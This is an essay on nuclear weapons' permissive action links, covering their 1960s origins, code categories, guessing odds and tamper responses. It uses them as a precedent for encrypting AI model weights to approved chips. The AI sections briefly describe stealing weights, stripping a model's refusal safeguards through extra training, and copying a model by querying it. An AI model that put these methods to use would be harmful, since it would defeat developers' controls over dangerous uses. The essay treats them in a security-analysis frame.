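# Permissive action links on nuclear weapons as a precedent for locking AI models

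## What is a permissive action link, and what would its counterpart for an AI model be?

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock on a nuclear weapon. American weapons laboratories developed it in the early 1960s, and in 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered it for US weapons in Europe. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the US Department of Defense's public handbook on nuclear weapons, defines a PAL as a device in or attached to a weapon system that blocks arming, launch or both until someone enters "a prescribed, discrete code or combination." Arming means readying the weapon so that a later signal can fire it.

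A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that keeps anyone without the code from arming a nuclear weapon. Raiders who stole an American bomb from a depot near the front during the Cold War might have had the plutonium, high explosive and electronics it needed to work, but they could not have armed it without the code. Peter Feaver (2017) told a Senate committee, in testimony titled *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, that weapons stationed close to likely battlefields carried PALs in the later Cold War, and that the device left a stolen weapon inert. The lock works equally against people who hold the bomb lawfully but decide to use it without orders, such as an allied pilot or an American officer.

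Companies that build advanced AI also have to worry about theft. A model depends on a file of numbers, and anyone who copies the file has, for most purposes, the model. One proposal is to encrypt the file so that the model runs only on approved chips, which some writers have called a permissive action link for AI. Whether the history of nuclear locks supports this idea depends on what the locks did and what they relied on.

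### Having a weapon and being able to use it

A PAL separates custody of a nuclear weapon from use control, two things that normally go together. The Department of Defense instruction *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) defines custody as responsibility for controlling and moving a weapon and for access to it, so whoever has custody physically has the weapon. Use control covers all the measures that allow authorised use and "prevent or delay" unauthorised use.

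NATO built its arrangements around this split. *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of a Department of Defense manual, describes procedures under which an American unit kept custody of the weapons that allied forces would deliver in wartime and handed them over only when a valid order arrived. Such guards protect custody, and the PAL is meant to prevent unauthorized use if the guards fail or are themselves the threat.

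The PAL is only one part of use control. The 1996 manual also lists a command that disables critical parts of a warhead, sensors that trigger the same result when they detect tampering, and the practice of storing critical components separately until the order comes. Intercontinental missiles need a code before launch, but the manual treats this as a feature of the missile system, not the warhead. Feaver divides use control into hardware, such as the PAL; software, meaning the rules about who has the codes and who may pass them on; and "wetware", the people who follow the rules or don't. He considers people more important than rules, and rules more important than devices, because past reviews of nuclear command found trouble with procedures and people more often than with equipment.

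Official descriptions of these controls are more cautious than Feaver's "inert". The Department of Defense's 2024 instruction defines "prevent" as making an event as unlikely as possible, without implying absolute assurance. The 1996 manual describes a PAL as delaying a deliberate attempt to set off the weapon. The definition in the Department of Energy's *Use Control* refers to precluding or delaying unauthorised detonation.

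A lock that only delays unauthorised use is still useful if forces can recover the weapon before someone defeats the lock. The two tenets of the military's security standard are to keep unauthorised people away from nuclear weapons and, if that fails, to do whatever is necessary to regain control of the weapon immediately.

### Accidents and intruders

Nuclear engineers distinguish safety from security. Safety concerns accidents such as a fire, a lightning strike, a crash or a dropped crate. According to the Department of Defense's handbook, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation before a weapon receives its enabling and arming signals must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions. In an accident, the limit is one in a million.

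One part that meets these limits is the stronglink, a switch that blocks electrical energy from the firing system until it receives one particular pattern of long and short pulses. Engineers choose a pattern that lightning or static electricity will practically never produce by chance. The pattern does not have to be secret to prevent such accidents, although the handbook compares the stronglink to a combination lock.

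Security deals with threats from people. The 2024 instruction defines it as protection against loss of custody, theft, unauthorised access, sabotage and the like. A probability such as one in a million is much harder to establish for security, because a thief can study the design, learn from a failed attempt and attack the weakest point. The PAL is a security device, and a secret code is essential to it.

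Two details of the 2024 instruction are relevant to the later comparison with AI. Its definition of "deliberate unauthorized use" includes the theft of a nuclear explosive, whether or not the thief could set it off. It also covers digital as well as physical means of access to a weapon. The reference to digital access is a recent addition, but the basic standards had not changed in substance since 1960, according to *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, the Department of Defense announcement that accompanied the instruction.

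Still, a designer has to consider safety and security together, because a new lock adds parts and wiring to the weapon. The 1996 manual requires engineers to check any use-control design against the safety requirements too.

### The code and the order

The authorisation to use a nuclear weapon is an authenticated order, and it is separate from the enabling code, which unlocks the weapon. Talk of the president carrying "the nuclear codes" confuses the two. Knight-Boyle (2025) calls this a common misconception in *All the King's Weapons*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists. The card that the president carries, known as the "biscuit", holds a code that proves only that the speaker is the president and does not unlock any weapon.

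As far as the open record shows, the president's part is to identify himself to the command centre, probably the one at the Pentagon, and give the order. Officers there turn it into an encrypted message, reportedly about 150 characters long, that contains the chosen strike plan, the launch time and two types of code. A launch crew checks the authentication codes against a sealed card from a locked safe to confirm that the order is genuine. Separate codes unlock the missiles and warheads. The Congressional Research Service, which prepares briefings for Congress, also says that the president identifies himself before giving the order, and adds that neither Congress nor the military can overrule him.

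A crew could in principle learn the enabling code and unlock a weapon it had no right to use, or receive a genuine order to use a weapon but be unable to arm it without the code. Official vocabulary does not always separate authorization from unlocking. In the handbook, "authorization code" refers to a code that bomber crews need for a pre-arming circuit, so it functions as an unlocking code.

### Always and never

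All these arrangements respond to what insiders call the always/never rule, which is that a nuclear weapon must always work when the president orders its use and never detonate otherwise. Feaver argues that an enemy who believed a clever first strike would leave the American arsenal unusable would have a strong incentive to strike early in a crisis. A single unauthorised detonation, meanwhile, might set off an escalation that nobody could stop. Measures that help meet one demand tend to undermine the other. Giving junior commanders the power to fire makes it harder for an enemy to paralyse the arsenal, but easier for a confused or rogue officer to start a war. A lock makes unauthorised use harder, but it leaves the weapon useless if the code doesn't arrive when it is needed. Feaver sees no single best solution and thinks governments have to keep adjusting the balance as technology and the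 strategic situation change.

### What a thief gets by copying a model

An AI model consists of its weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, and the code to run them. Training gradually adjusts the weights over an enormous quantity of text and other data, and the result is a file that a computer can store, send and copy like any other.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda based on the views of more than 20 specialists in industry, government and research, explains why a model's weights are worth stealing. Training a leading model takes hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing, data and engineering, and someone who steals the weights gets the result without doing that work. A rival state could gain years of technological progress.

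Theft also ends the developer's control over how people use the model. Many of the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests are in its weights, and Gekker and colleagues cite research in which a fairly small number of extra training examples removed these safeguards while the model kept its abilities. This is worse than tricking a model into what may be a single bad answer, because someone who has the weights can make a permanently unrestricted version and share it.

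A developer's simplest protection is custody, which means keeping the weights on machines it controls and letting customers send questions and receive answers. But a stolen copy of the weights is harder to notice than a missing bomb because the original stays in place, so the developer may not find out for a long time.

### Locking the weights to a chip

Hardware-locked weights are an attempt to protect a model file as a PAL protects a bomb, by preventing its use even after its owner has lost control of it. Encryption scrambles the file so that only someone with the encryption key, a long secret number, can turn it back into usable weights. This routinely protects files on a disk or crossing a network. But a computer has to decrypt the weights to compute with them, and anyone who controls the computer may then be able to read them.

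A secure enclave is a protected region of a processor, meant to keep data hidden from the machine's owner and its other software even while the enclave computes on that data. Engineers often call the enclave a trusted execution environment and this use of it "confidential computing".

The key-holder, usually a server, needs to know that a distant chip has such an enclave and is running the right software in it. In a process called attestation, the chip produces signed evidence of what it is and what it is running, and the key-holder checks this evidence before releasing the key. The chip then decrypts the weights and runs the model inside the enclave. A thief who has copied only the encrypted file cannot use the weights.

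Proposals differ over who would operate the lock, and why. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) treats it mainly as a commercial tool that would let a company distribute its weights while making them useless without authorised hardware. It likens the lock to digital rights management, the technology that keeps people from copying films. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) is about agreements between states. It proposes putting a security processor in a tamper-proof casing on the AI chip. The weights would leave the device only in encrypted form, possibly so that only certain other devices could decrypt them.

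*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes "model locking", the scheme closest to nuclear practice. Chips would encrypt a model's weights during training, and it would stay unusable outside authorised environments until an oversight body granted a key. That body might be a national regulator, a treaty organisation or a group of safety evaluators.

The nuclear terms apply reasonably well to AI models. Custody corresponds to possessing a copy of the model file, the enabling code to the encryption key, and authorisation to a decision that the holder may run the model. In the model-locking proposal, one body would both make that decision and grant the key, though it also allows for releases that need several parties to agree. The "always" and "never" requirements apply too, since a hospital or an army that depends on a locked model needs the key to arrive every time.

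It is much less clear that the conditions that made the nuclear locks useful also hold for a model. A bomb is a single object with the lock buried inside it, and soldiers can recover it, whereas nobody can recover a file once copies have spread. Some protective features do have counterparts in computing. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that would respond to tampering by deleting the key they need to start up, as some commercial security modules already do. But Gekker and colleagues warn that current enclaves were not built to withstand a sustained attack by the most capable adversaries. They also note that an attacker can steal a model without touching the lock, by asking it a great many questions and training a new model on the answers.

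## Why did the United States put coded locks on its nuclear weapons?

The United States built its first coded locks because it had put nuclear weapons where its allies could reach them. By the summer of 1960, complete American bombs were on aircraft owned and piloted by other NATO countries. Members of Congress doubted that the United States still controlled these weapons as the law required, and President Kennedy came to share their doubt. He ordered the locks in June 1962. His science adviser expected the work to take about two years, but it went on into the mid-1970s.

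### Allied aircraft on alert

In December 1957, two months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, NATO's heads of government agreed in Paris to keep stocks of nuclear warheads in Europe. The allies would own the aircraft and missiles and protect the storage sites from outside attack, while American detachments kept custody of the warheads. NATO's military headquarters defined American custody as control so tight that it "would take an act of force" to get a weapon without authorisation. *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), a once top-secret account by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), reports that nobody specified how much force.

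American custodians usually controlled a weapon by holding back one of its parts. The Honest John, a short-range rocket, could not detonate without its arming plug, so an American kept the plug apart from the warhead until an authenticated order arrived. Adding the missing part took time, and some weapons had to be ready within minutes. Crews mounted the warheads on Thor and Jupiter missiles in advance, and a launch required two keys, one held by an American custodian and the other by an officer of the host country. The Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy) wrote that American custody then "hung by the thin thread" of one key.

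Weapons on aircraft were even harder to control. In January 1960 General Lauris Norstad, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, decided to put allied strike squadrons on quick reaction alert with complete nuclear weapons aboard, and the procedure took effect that July. For allies he considered capable, Norstad authorised two aircraft per squadron, ready to go in fifteen minutes. By 1962 the normal number was four. The rules required an American custodian to keep each weapon under his control until Norstad released it, but because the complete bomb was already on the aircraft, that control consisted of a guard standing nearby.

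### Whether American control met the law

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 prohibited anyone, including a foreign government, from possessing an American atomic weapon. The Act did not use the word "custody," which Secretary of State John Foster Dulles introduced in Paris in 1957. Critics in Congress objected that the Pentagon was replacing "possession" with "custody" and basing looser procedures on the new term.

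These critics sat on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear weapons for both houses of Congress, and they disagreed about when the United States lost possession. At a hearing on 2 February 1960, the acting chairman, Representative Chet Holifield, was willing to treat a guarded weapon on a parked aircraft as almost equal to one in a guarded storage bunker, but he had no doubt that possession ended "after the wheels are up." Senator Clinton Anderson thought it ended earlier, when a crew loaded an American bomb onto an allied aircraft, and he proposed legislation to openly permit joint possession.

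The Defense and State Departments denied any breach. They argued that American control over a weapon's release amounted to possession, and that the president could let armed allied aircraft take off once an attack was imminent. The Eisenhower administration also opposed a bill on joint possession because it might limit American freedom of action.

### The committee's tour and Agnew's proposal

Late in 1960 a subcommittee under Holifield visited 15 nuclear weapon installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. The National Security Archive (2019), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, dates the tour to early 1960. But according to the Pentagon's account, the committee authorised the tour in the autumn and its members returned in December. State Department papers from the time match this timing.

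Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, went with them. In the best-known account of the trip, the visitors found a German or Turkish aircraft on the runway with nuclear weapons loaded and a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When someone asked what he would do if the pilot tried to take off, the sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb.

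The details of the story are uncertain, including the country, but nobody disputes the alert procedure behind it. Agnew's advice was sensible. Another pilot could replace a dead one, so the sentry's best chance of preventing the weapon's use was to damage it. But he could have done little against a whole garrison.

The committee also worried about garrisons. Turkish officers had overthrown their government in 1960, and committee staff later told the State Department that the leaders of an army coup might seize "inadequately protected weapons" and threaten their rivals with them. The committee staff had heard that Norstad twice came close to ordering every weapon out of Turkey during the coup. Norstad denied this and said his own staff had only made a routine check that the evacuation plans were up to date. Even before the coup, in early 1959, the State Department planner Henry Owen had argued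 against putting missiles in Turkey because they "could not easily be recalled if an irresponsible Turkish government came to power."

Holifield's subcommittee delivered its report early in 1961, as Kennedy was taking office. The members accused the State and Defense Departments of failing to comply with the intent of the Atomic Energy Act and expressed "serious doubt" that weapons on alert aircraft met the ban on foreign possession. Holifield had been more lenient a year earlier, when he was willing to accept a guarded aircraft on the ground. The members proposed that the government either submit its alert procedures to Congress or stop stretching the law. They listed six possible arrangements for nuclear weapons in NATO, from exclusive American possession to handing weapons over to individual allies. They also recommended, among other practical measures, a permissive action link on every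 nuclear weapon in NATO Europe.

Meanwhile, a memo by Agnew, which Los Alamos sent on 5 January 1961, proposed putting a small coded receiver in a hard-to-reach place inside the weapon. The receiver would interrupt the arming circuits until it got the right signal. In effect, this restored the custodians' old method of holding back a part, with a number in place of the part. An American could supply the number in moments, so the weapon could stay on the aircraft and still be unusable without it.

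### Kennedy's halt

Members of the new Kennedy administration repeatedly said they wanted to get the "nuclear genie back in the bottle." In February 1961 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that built the weapons, held up President Eisenhower's last order to send weapons to the forces so that Kennedy could review it. On 6 April the White House issued a memorandum on securing nuclear weapons in NATO Europe against unauthorised use. On 20 May Kennedy let shipments for American forces go ahead but allowed no additional weapons for allied forces. According to the National Security Archive, he wondered whether American control of the weapons assigned to allies "actually conformed to law." He and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, kept the halt on additional weapons for allied forces until plans for the locks were under way.

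The Pentagon was divided. Marvin Stern, a research official there, proposed mechanical and electronic "interlocks" in the summer of 1961, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior officers, concluded that the existing system needed no changes. According to a National Security Archive summary reprinted in OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, John Pender of the State Department's legal office read both sides' papers and pointed out that a lock could not prevent anyone from seizing a weapon. It therefore might not settle the dispute with Congress about custody, he reasoned, though it would probably remove the main motive for seizing one.

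The objection was shrewd, because the law prohibited foreign possession and an ally who holds a locked bomb still possesses it. But Congress cared about possession because someone else might use the weapon, and the lock addressed that danger. Pender was more troubled by the Joint Chiefs' paper, which gave him the impression that units in the field would fire their nuclear weapons when they saw fit, without waiting for the president. That concern applied to American troops as much as to allied ones.

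The Berlin crisis of 1961 added pressure. On 31 August Kennedy asked for urgent attention to the control of nuclear weapons in Europe, and a task force under General Earle Partridge reported in October. The task force considered the safeguards on weapons under American control adequate, but it recommended steps to prevent the seizure of weapons assigned to allied forces. It also wanted the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission to prioritize developing permissive links.

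By then the halt was starting to cause political problems. The United States had promised nuclear support for aircraft and missiles that its allies were buying and training crews to operate. In March 1962 Roswell Gilpatrick, the deputy secretary of defense, warned Kennedy that withholding the warheads would be extremely disruptive to the alliance. He asked permission to resume shipments and reported that the Pentagon was developing a permissive action link for the allies' weapons as an urgent priority. Kennedy agreed on 6 April. The written order, issued four days later, authorised the shipments and required the Atomic Energy Commission to produce the locks as soon as practicable. Some bombs for allied air forces stayed on hold pending further review.

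The locks therefore solved a diplomatic problem as well as a military one. Without them, Kennedy would have had to either break a promise to the allies or expand an arrangement whose legality he doubted.

### Wiesner's memo

Kennedy then asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, how quickly the locks could go in and what they would cost. Wiesner replied on 29 May 1962 in a memo attached to National Security Action Memorandum 160, the order Kennedy issued a week later (The White House, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*, 1962).

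Wiesner thought that the government first had to decide what it wanted a lock to do, and he ranked four possible objectives by technical difficulty. The easiest was to protect weapons against "an individual psychotic." The second was to meet the legal and political requirements of American control. The third was to prevent American or allied forces from using the weapons without authorisation in a tense crisis or in combat. The hardest was to make a weapon useless to an organised group or a foreign power that had seized it by force.

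Wiesner thought existing precautions already protected, at least partly, against a lone psychotic. The locks then available would add "probably decisive" protection against such a person and would certainly deter troops from unauthorised use. But they could not fully protect a captured weapon. He wrote that this would require further development, so that the weapon destroyed itself if anyone tried to bypass the lock.

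Wiesner gave Kennedy a technical case for the locks but set aside the legal and political requirements as beyond the scope of his review, even though doubts about the law had done much to start the affair. He left open whether a locked American bomb on a German aircraft complied with the Atomic Energy Act.

The equipment varied by weapon. Most aircraft bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that needed a preset numerical code. For some bombs that were difficult to refit, Wiesner proposed a mechanical combination lock over the socket for the arming plug. Custodians would store the plugs for those bombs, and for the Honest John, the Nike Hercules anti-aircraft missile and the 8-inch artillery shell, in safes that could destroy their contents. The Davy Crockett, a very small weapon that troops might carry close to the front, would get no equipment.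 Wiesner admitted that the equipment had shortcomings, and he planned on the combination locks only until engineers had something better.

The Atomic Energy Commission worked out five possible programmes for him. Each covered more weapons than the one before, as the dates and costs in the White House papers show:

| Programme | Weapons covered | Estimated completion | Total cost ($ million) | Cost in fiscal year 1963 ($ million) |
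|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Jupiter warheads in Turkey and Italy; bombs for allied aircraft normally on quick reaction alert | June 1963 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| II | All weapons for allied NATO forces, except those for British delivery systems based in Britain | October 1963 | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| III | All weapons for allied NATO forces, including the British ones | December 1963 | 10.2 | 8.7 |
| IV | The same, plus weapons for American forces committed to NATO, except those on American systems based in Britain | March 1964 | 15.2 | 10.7 |
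| V | The same, plus American weapons based in Britain and those for attack aircraft on carriers in European waters | August 1964 | 23.4 | 10.7 |

Extending the locks from allied forces to American forces on the Continent added $5 million, and including Britain and the carriers added another $8.2 million. The broadest programme cost about eight times as much as the narrowest, but Wiesner called the expense relatively small and told Kennedy he could decide on policy grounds alone.

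On 6 June Kennedy chose the broadest version, committing the government to buy locks for all nuclear weapons that it had sent or would send to NATO commands, "for both non-U.S. and U.S. forces." He gave no reason in the order for including the Americans. Wiesner's concern about troops under stress explicitly covered them, as did Pender's complaint about commanders who might not wait for the president. Kennedy may also have had a diplomatic motive, because locking only the allies' weapons would have made Washington's distrust of them obvious. He did tell the Pentagon to consult the State Department about the political problems of having weapons assigned to both American and allied forces.

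The order covered only weapons for NATO commands, so it did not apply to the Minuteman missiles in silos in the United States. Kennedy also asked for urgent research into more advanced locks. Wiesner had recommended that the research include self-destruct mechanisms and an electronic lock that designers could build into all future weapons.

### How long it took

The first test came within five months, during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Some American weapons in Europe had locks by then, but the Jupiters in Turkey did not, even though all five programmes included those missiles. Kennedy had the Joint Chiefs order the American commander in Turkey to destroy the missiles if anyone tried to launch them without the president's explicit permission. Agnew had given the sentry similar advice. The United States withdrew the Jupiters in 1963, the year Wiesner had expected them to have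 locks.

On 22 March 1963, nine months after Kennedy's decision, the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) put the locks for NATO's weapons in the government's highest priority category. The original timetable still slipped. Wiesner had estimated that the entire programme would be finished in August 1964, but in a letter to Bundy on 22 July 1964, the Department of Defense (1964) described a modified installation plan and listed requirements for 1964, 1965 and 1966.

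The United States may have adopted the locks partly because it had a growing number of weapons to secure. The number of tactical nuclear weapons in Western Europe rose by 60 per cent between 1961 and the end of 1963, according to the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), and plans in early 1964 would have almost tripled the number for allied forces. By the late 1960s, NATO Europe held about 7,000 American nuclear weapons. Many officers disliked the locks because they feared the locks might keep a weapon from working when they needed it.

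The gaps became alarming in 1974, when Greece and Turkey, two NATO members that hosted American nuclear weapons, came into conflict. Greece's military government organised a coup in Cyprus on 15 July, and Turkey invaded the island five days later. The Department of Defense's *The Cyprus Crisis and Discord along NATO's Southern Flank* describes how the Greek government collapsed and Greece then withdrew its forces from NATO's military structure. Turkey later closed American intelligence stations in retaliation for a cut in military aid.

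According to *At the Abyss* (2004), a memoir by former Air Force secretary Thomas Reed, Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger learned in 1974 that many tactical nuclear weapons still had no permissive action links, and that some commanders in two quarrelling NATO countries, presumably Greece and Turkey, wanted the weapons. During the Cyprus crisis that year, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger assured the British foreign secretary that the nuclear weapons in both countries "had been secured." If Reed is right about the missing locks, that security must have depended largely on guards and storage.

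The weapons in Turkey were still a concern a year later, in August 1975, when Schlesinger discussed with President Gerald Ford how to remove them if necessary. According to the National Security Archive, he suggested telling the Turkish government that there had been some "mistake" and then getting the weapons out. General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, thought that the Turks had behaved responsibly. But he mentioned that while they were taking over American facilities "a couple of Turks wandered into these areas", apparently meaning the places where the weapons were.

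The government finished installing the locks about two years after the 1974 crisis. However, Peter Stein and Peter Feaver's book *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons* (1987) reports that about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks in 1981. These claims seem to conflict, but the most likely explanation is that they count different things. By 1976 every weapon in the programme had a coded lock of some kind, and about half had mechanical combination locks. The Pentagon's definition of a permissive action link includes combination locks. Some official lists use the term only for electromechanical switches and count combination locks separately, and by that definition the programme was only about half complete in 1981.

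The weapons with mechanical locks fit this explanation. They included the 8-inch shell, the Honest John and the Nike Hercules, which had already been awkward cases in 1962. They kept five-digit combination locks even after newer weapons such as the Lance missile had multiple-code switches. Only later locks disabled the weapon when someone tampered with them. So almost twenty years after Wiesner's memo, the older weapons still had the kind of lock that he had recommended as a stopgap and had warned could not fully protect a weapon from captors.

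## How does a permissive action link work, and how hard is it to bypass?

To arm a nuclear weapon, a crew sends electrical signals through a series of switches, and a single open switch blocks the signals. A permissive action link is one of these switches. It sits inside the weapon, and the crew closes it by entering the correct code from outside.

Engineers first designed this kind of switch to prevent accidents. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001), written by a veteran of weapon safety at Sandia, recounts its history. Sandia was responsible for much of a weapon's electrical system. From the late 1950s it worked to equip warheads with environmental sensing devices, which keep a weapon from arming until they detect the physical conditions of a real delivery. A missile warhead, for instance, should undergo strong acceleration and then free fall.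 But soldiers carry a demolition charge into place by hand, so it experiences nothing distinctive enough to sense. Donald Wilkes, a Sandia engineer, had invented an electromechanical switch that could solve this problem. It responded to a particular series of pulses from outside the weapon, which took the place of the missing physical conditions.

Harold Agnew heard about the switch at a routine briefing in 1960. After his tour of the NATO bases that winter, he realised that it could also prevent unauthorised use of a weapon. Sandia called it a "prescribed action link" until the armed services, then arguing with civilian officials over control of the weapons, insisted on "permissive".

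### Switches against accidents

American weapons still have safety devices that are easy to confuse with the lock. The Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Principles of Nuclear Weapons Security and Safety* (1997) describes a barrier around the detonation system that keeps out stray electricity. A switch called the strong link lets electricity through the barrier only after receiving one unmistakable pattern of pulses. Inside the barrier are weak links, parts that fail under less heat or shock than the barrier can withstand. In a crash or a fire, the weak links should fail first, disabling the weapon before the barrier gives way.

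Modern designs use two strong links. One responds to a deliberate signal from the operator and the other to the weapon's motion during a real delivery. If each has a one in a thousand chance of failing in an accident, and the failures are independent, both fail in one accident in a million, which is the military's limit. The accuracy of this result depends on the accuracy of the estimates. Stevens objects to a similar calculation, for a different safety requirement, because combining probabilities this way tends to obscure the errors in each one.

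The U.S. Department of Defense handbook describes safety in terms of how things fail, and says designers rely mostly on passive measures, which work whether or not anyone intervenes. Environmental sensing devices would also hinder a thief who had a warhead but no missile, although engineers did not design the strong link to stop a thief.

Sandia has always kept the lock separate from the safety devices, both in the hardware and in its own organisation. Stevens explains that this is partly because one switch could not do both jobs well, as they need different timing. The lock should open soon after a proper order arrives, so that the crew is ready to act. A safety switch should close as late as possible, ideally once the weapon is irrevocably on its way to a target, because an accident becomes more dangerous after it closes.

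A locked bomb can still be less safe than its designers intended. The B61-5 bomb went on alert in Europe aboard ageing F-4 aircraft that could not send the signal for its strong link, a safety device, in flight. Stevens wanted the loading crew to send the signal when they entered the lock's code, as late as practical. The Air Force chose instead to take the strong link out of use when crews loaded the bomb, so the bombs stood alert without one of their two protections against accidental detonation.

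### From combination locks to twelve-digit codes

The locks themselves developed over about 25 years. Officials sort the coded switches into categories by letter, and public lists have no category E.

| Lock | Code | Examples of weapons | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination lock | Three to five digits | 8-inch artillery shell, Honest John, Nike Hercules | A physical obstacle to preparing the weapon |
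| Category A | One four-digit code | Pershing 1a missile | An electromechanical switch worked from a portable controller |
| Category B | One four-digit code | B43 and B57-2 bombs | Entry from the cockpit, relocking, changing the code; limited tries in later versions |
| Category C | One six-digit code | Unclear | A longer code with limited tries |
| Category D | Several six-digit codes | Lance missile, B83 bomb, air- and sea-launched cruise missiles | Different codes for different groups of weapons and purposes |
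| Category F | Several twelve-digit codes | B61-3 and B61-4 bombs, Pershing II, ground-launched cruise missile | Much longer codes |

The mechanical locks worked much like the lock on a safe. Some kept a necessary part out of the weapon, and others covered the controls a crew needed. On some four-digit versions, two people each knew half the combination, so neither could open the lock alone.

Category A replaced the dial with an electrical code. A crew had to enter four digits on the ground, using a portable controller plugged into the weapon. Kits were available in 1961 to Air Force units with custody of missiles, about seven months after the funding arrived and before Kennedy's order of June 1962.

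Category B was for bombs. It needed fewer wires, which made it practical to enter the code from the cockpit, so an aircraft could take off with its bomb still locked. Crews could also check that they had the right code, relock the bomb and change the code. Changing the code matters because a code that many people have seen no longer gives much protection. Relocking matters because a government that unlocks its weapons in a crisis will want to lock them again afterwards.

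The sources disagree about whether category B limited wrong guesses. *Nuclear Weapons Surety* (1989), a report to the president on the year 1988 by the U.S. Department of Defense and U.S. Department of Energy, says categories A and B had no limit on tries. The Nuclear Weapon Archive lists a later version of category B that locked up after too many wrong codes and stayed locked until someone reset it. The report probably describes the basic version. Most accounts leave out category C, which may have been a late form of category B with two more digits in its code.

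Category D, designed for the short-range Lance missile, gave commanders new ways to use the locks because it could hold six different codes. Commanders could give a group of weapons a shared code and unlock them all with one message, while other weapons stayed locked. Other codes disabled the weapon or let a crew practise the procedure and get a realistic response without unlocking anything. Category F kept the multiple codes and doubled their length.

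By the end of 1988 the newest locks were on the weapons most likely to be near a front line or an ally's airfield. Warheads on missiles in American silos still had none and relied on the coded controls in the missile system.

### Why a short code can be enough

Whether a six-digit code is enough to lock a nuclear weapon depends mostly on how many guesses a thief gets.

A code of *d* digits has 10^*d* possible values. Call that number *N*, and suppose that whoever set the code picked it at random. A thief's first guess is right with probability 1/*N*. The second guess matters only if the first was wrong, which has probability (*N* − 1)/*N*, and it is then right with probability 1/(*N* − 1). Multiplied together, these again give 1/*N*. The same holds for every later guess, so the chance of finding the code within *k* different tries is

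*k*/10^*d*.

The real limit on the number of tries is not public. If it were ten, someone guessing a six-digit code would have a 10 in 1,000,000 chance of success, or 1 in 100,000. The chance would be 1 in 1,000 for a four-digit code and 1 in 100 billion for a twelve-digit code.

If the lock doesn't limit the number of tries, a thief with enough time can find the code by trying every possibility. A person who entered one code every ten seconds would get through all 10,000 four-digit codes in about 28 hours, and on average would find the right one in half that time. A million codes would take almost four months at the same pace, but a machine that could enter a thousand codes a second would get through them in under 17 minutes. Without a limit on tries, the code has to be long enough that the thief's equipment is unlikely to find it in the time the thief is willing to spend.

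If the lock allows only ten tries, more time or a faster machine won't help a thief guess the code. A bank card can rely on a four-digit number for the same reason, since the machine blocks the card after a few mistakes. The limit fails if the thief can reset the counter or copy the lock, because a thousand copies would give him ten thousand guesses. He can't copy a bomb that way, but he can easily copy an encrypted file, so encryption relies on keys far too long to guess.

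Extra codes make guessing somewhat easier. If all six codes in a category D lock would open the weapon, ten tries would have about a 1 in 17,000 chance of success. Capturing more weapons would also help, because a thief would get ten tries on each. With a hundred weapons, each with its own six-digit code, he would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of opening at least one. These odds are still poor for someone who can lose the use of a weapon by guessing wrong.

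However, the formula covers only blind guessing. It does not account for a thief who obtains the code from someone who knows it, or for attacks on the mechanism.

### Picking the lock

Picking a lock means making it open as if the right code had been entered. A skilled picker doesn't need to guess, because it may be possible to learn about the code by observing the mechanism as it works.

Sandia learned early how hard it is to rule out a bypass. It sent a prototype of Wilkes's switch to the National Security Agency, whose codebreakers spent about two weeks trying to pick it and failed. John Kane, who worked in the same Sandia division as Wilkes, was not satisfied, and after some experiments of his own he found a way to pick the switch.

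If Sandia had stopped testing after the codebreakers' attempt, the lock would still have been vulnerable despite the impressive result. Kane succeeded while working in the design group, and Stevens thinks that deep knowledge of small electromechanical switches may have mattered more than the independence from designers that people usually want in testers.

Sandia then made such attacks a regular part of its work and called them "blackhatting". It set up a division for them in 1963 and hired two outside firms to attack the competing designs until late 1965. Engineers normally test a weapon part against a specification, but nobody had defined which threats a lock had to withstand or for how long. The testers also examined only the protective hardware, not how the military stored, sent and changed the codes.

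### Going round the lock

A thief who cannot open the lock can try to make the weapon work without it. Stein and Feaver write in *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons* that designers saw preventing this as the real challenge from the beginning.

The earliest devices were simple additions to a weapon's existing wiring. Designers recognised that a knowledgeable person could bypass them fairly easily, so they buried the switch deep inside the weapon. This made bypassing the lock much harder, because an intruder would have to take the weapon apart to reach it and then put the weapon back together in working order. One weapon designer said bypassing a lock should be about as complex as taking out a patient's tonsils from the wrong end.

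Burying the link inside the weapon mainly delays an intruder, and an organised group that has taken the weapon to a workshop can take its time. Stopping such a group was the fourth and hardest of the objectives Wiesner set out for Kennedy.

Designers added a tamper response to stop an intruder who has time to work on the weapon. They enclosed the lock, or the whole weapon, in a protective skin. Breaking the skin causes the weapon to damage itself so badly that it cannot detonate, though the intruder may still get the plutonium. In the later locks, too many wrong codes have the same effect, according to Stein and Feaver, and the weapon must go back to the factory for reassembly. The Nuclear Weapon Archive describes the result more mildly, as a lockout.

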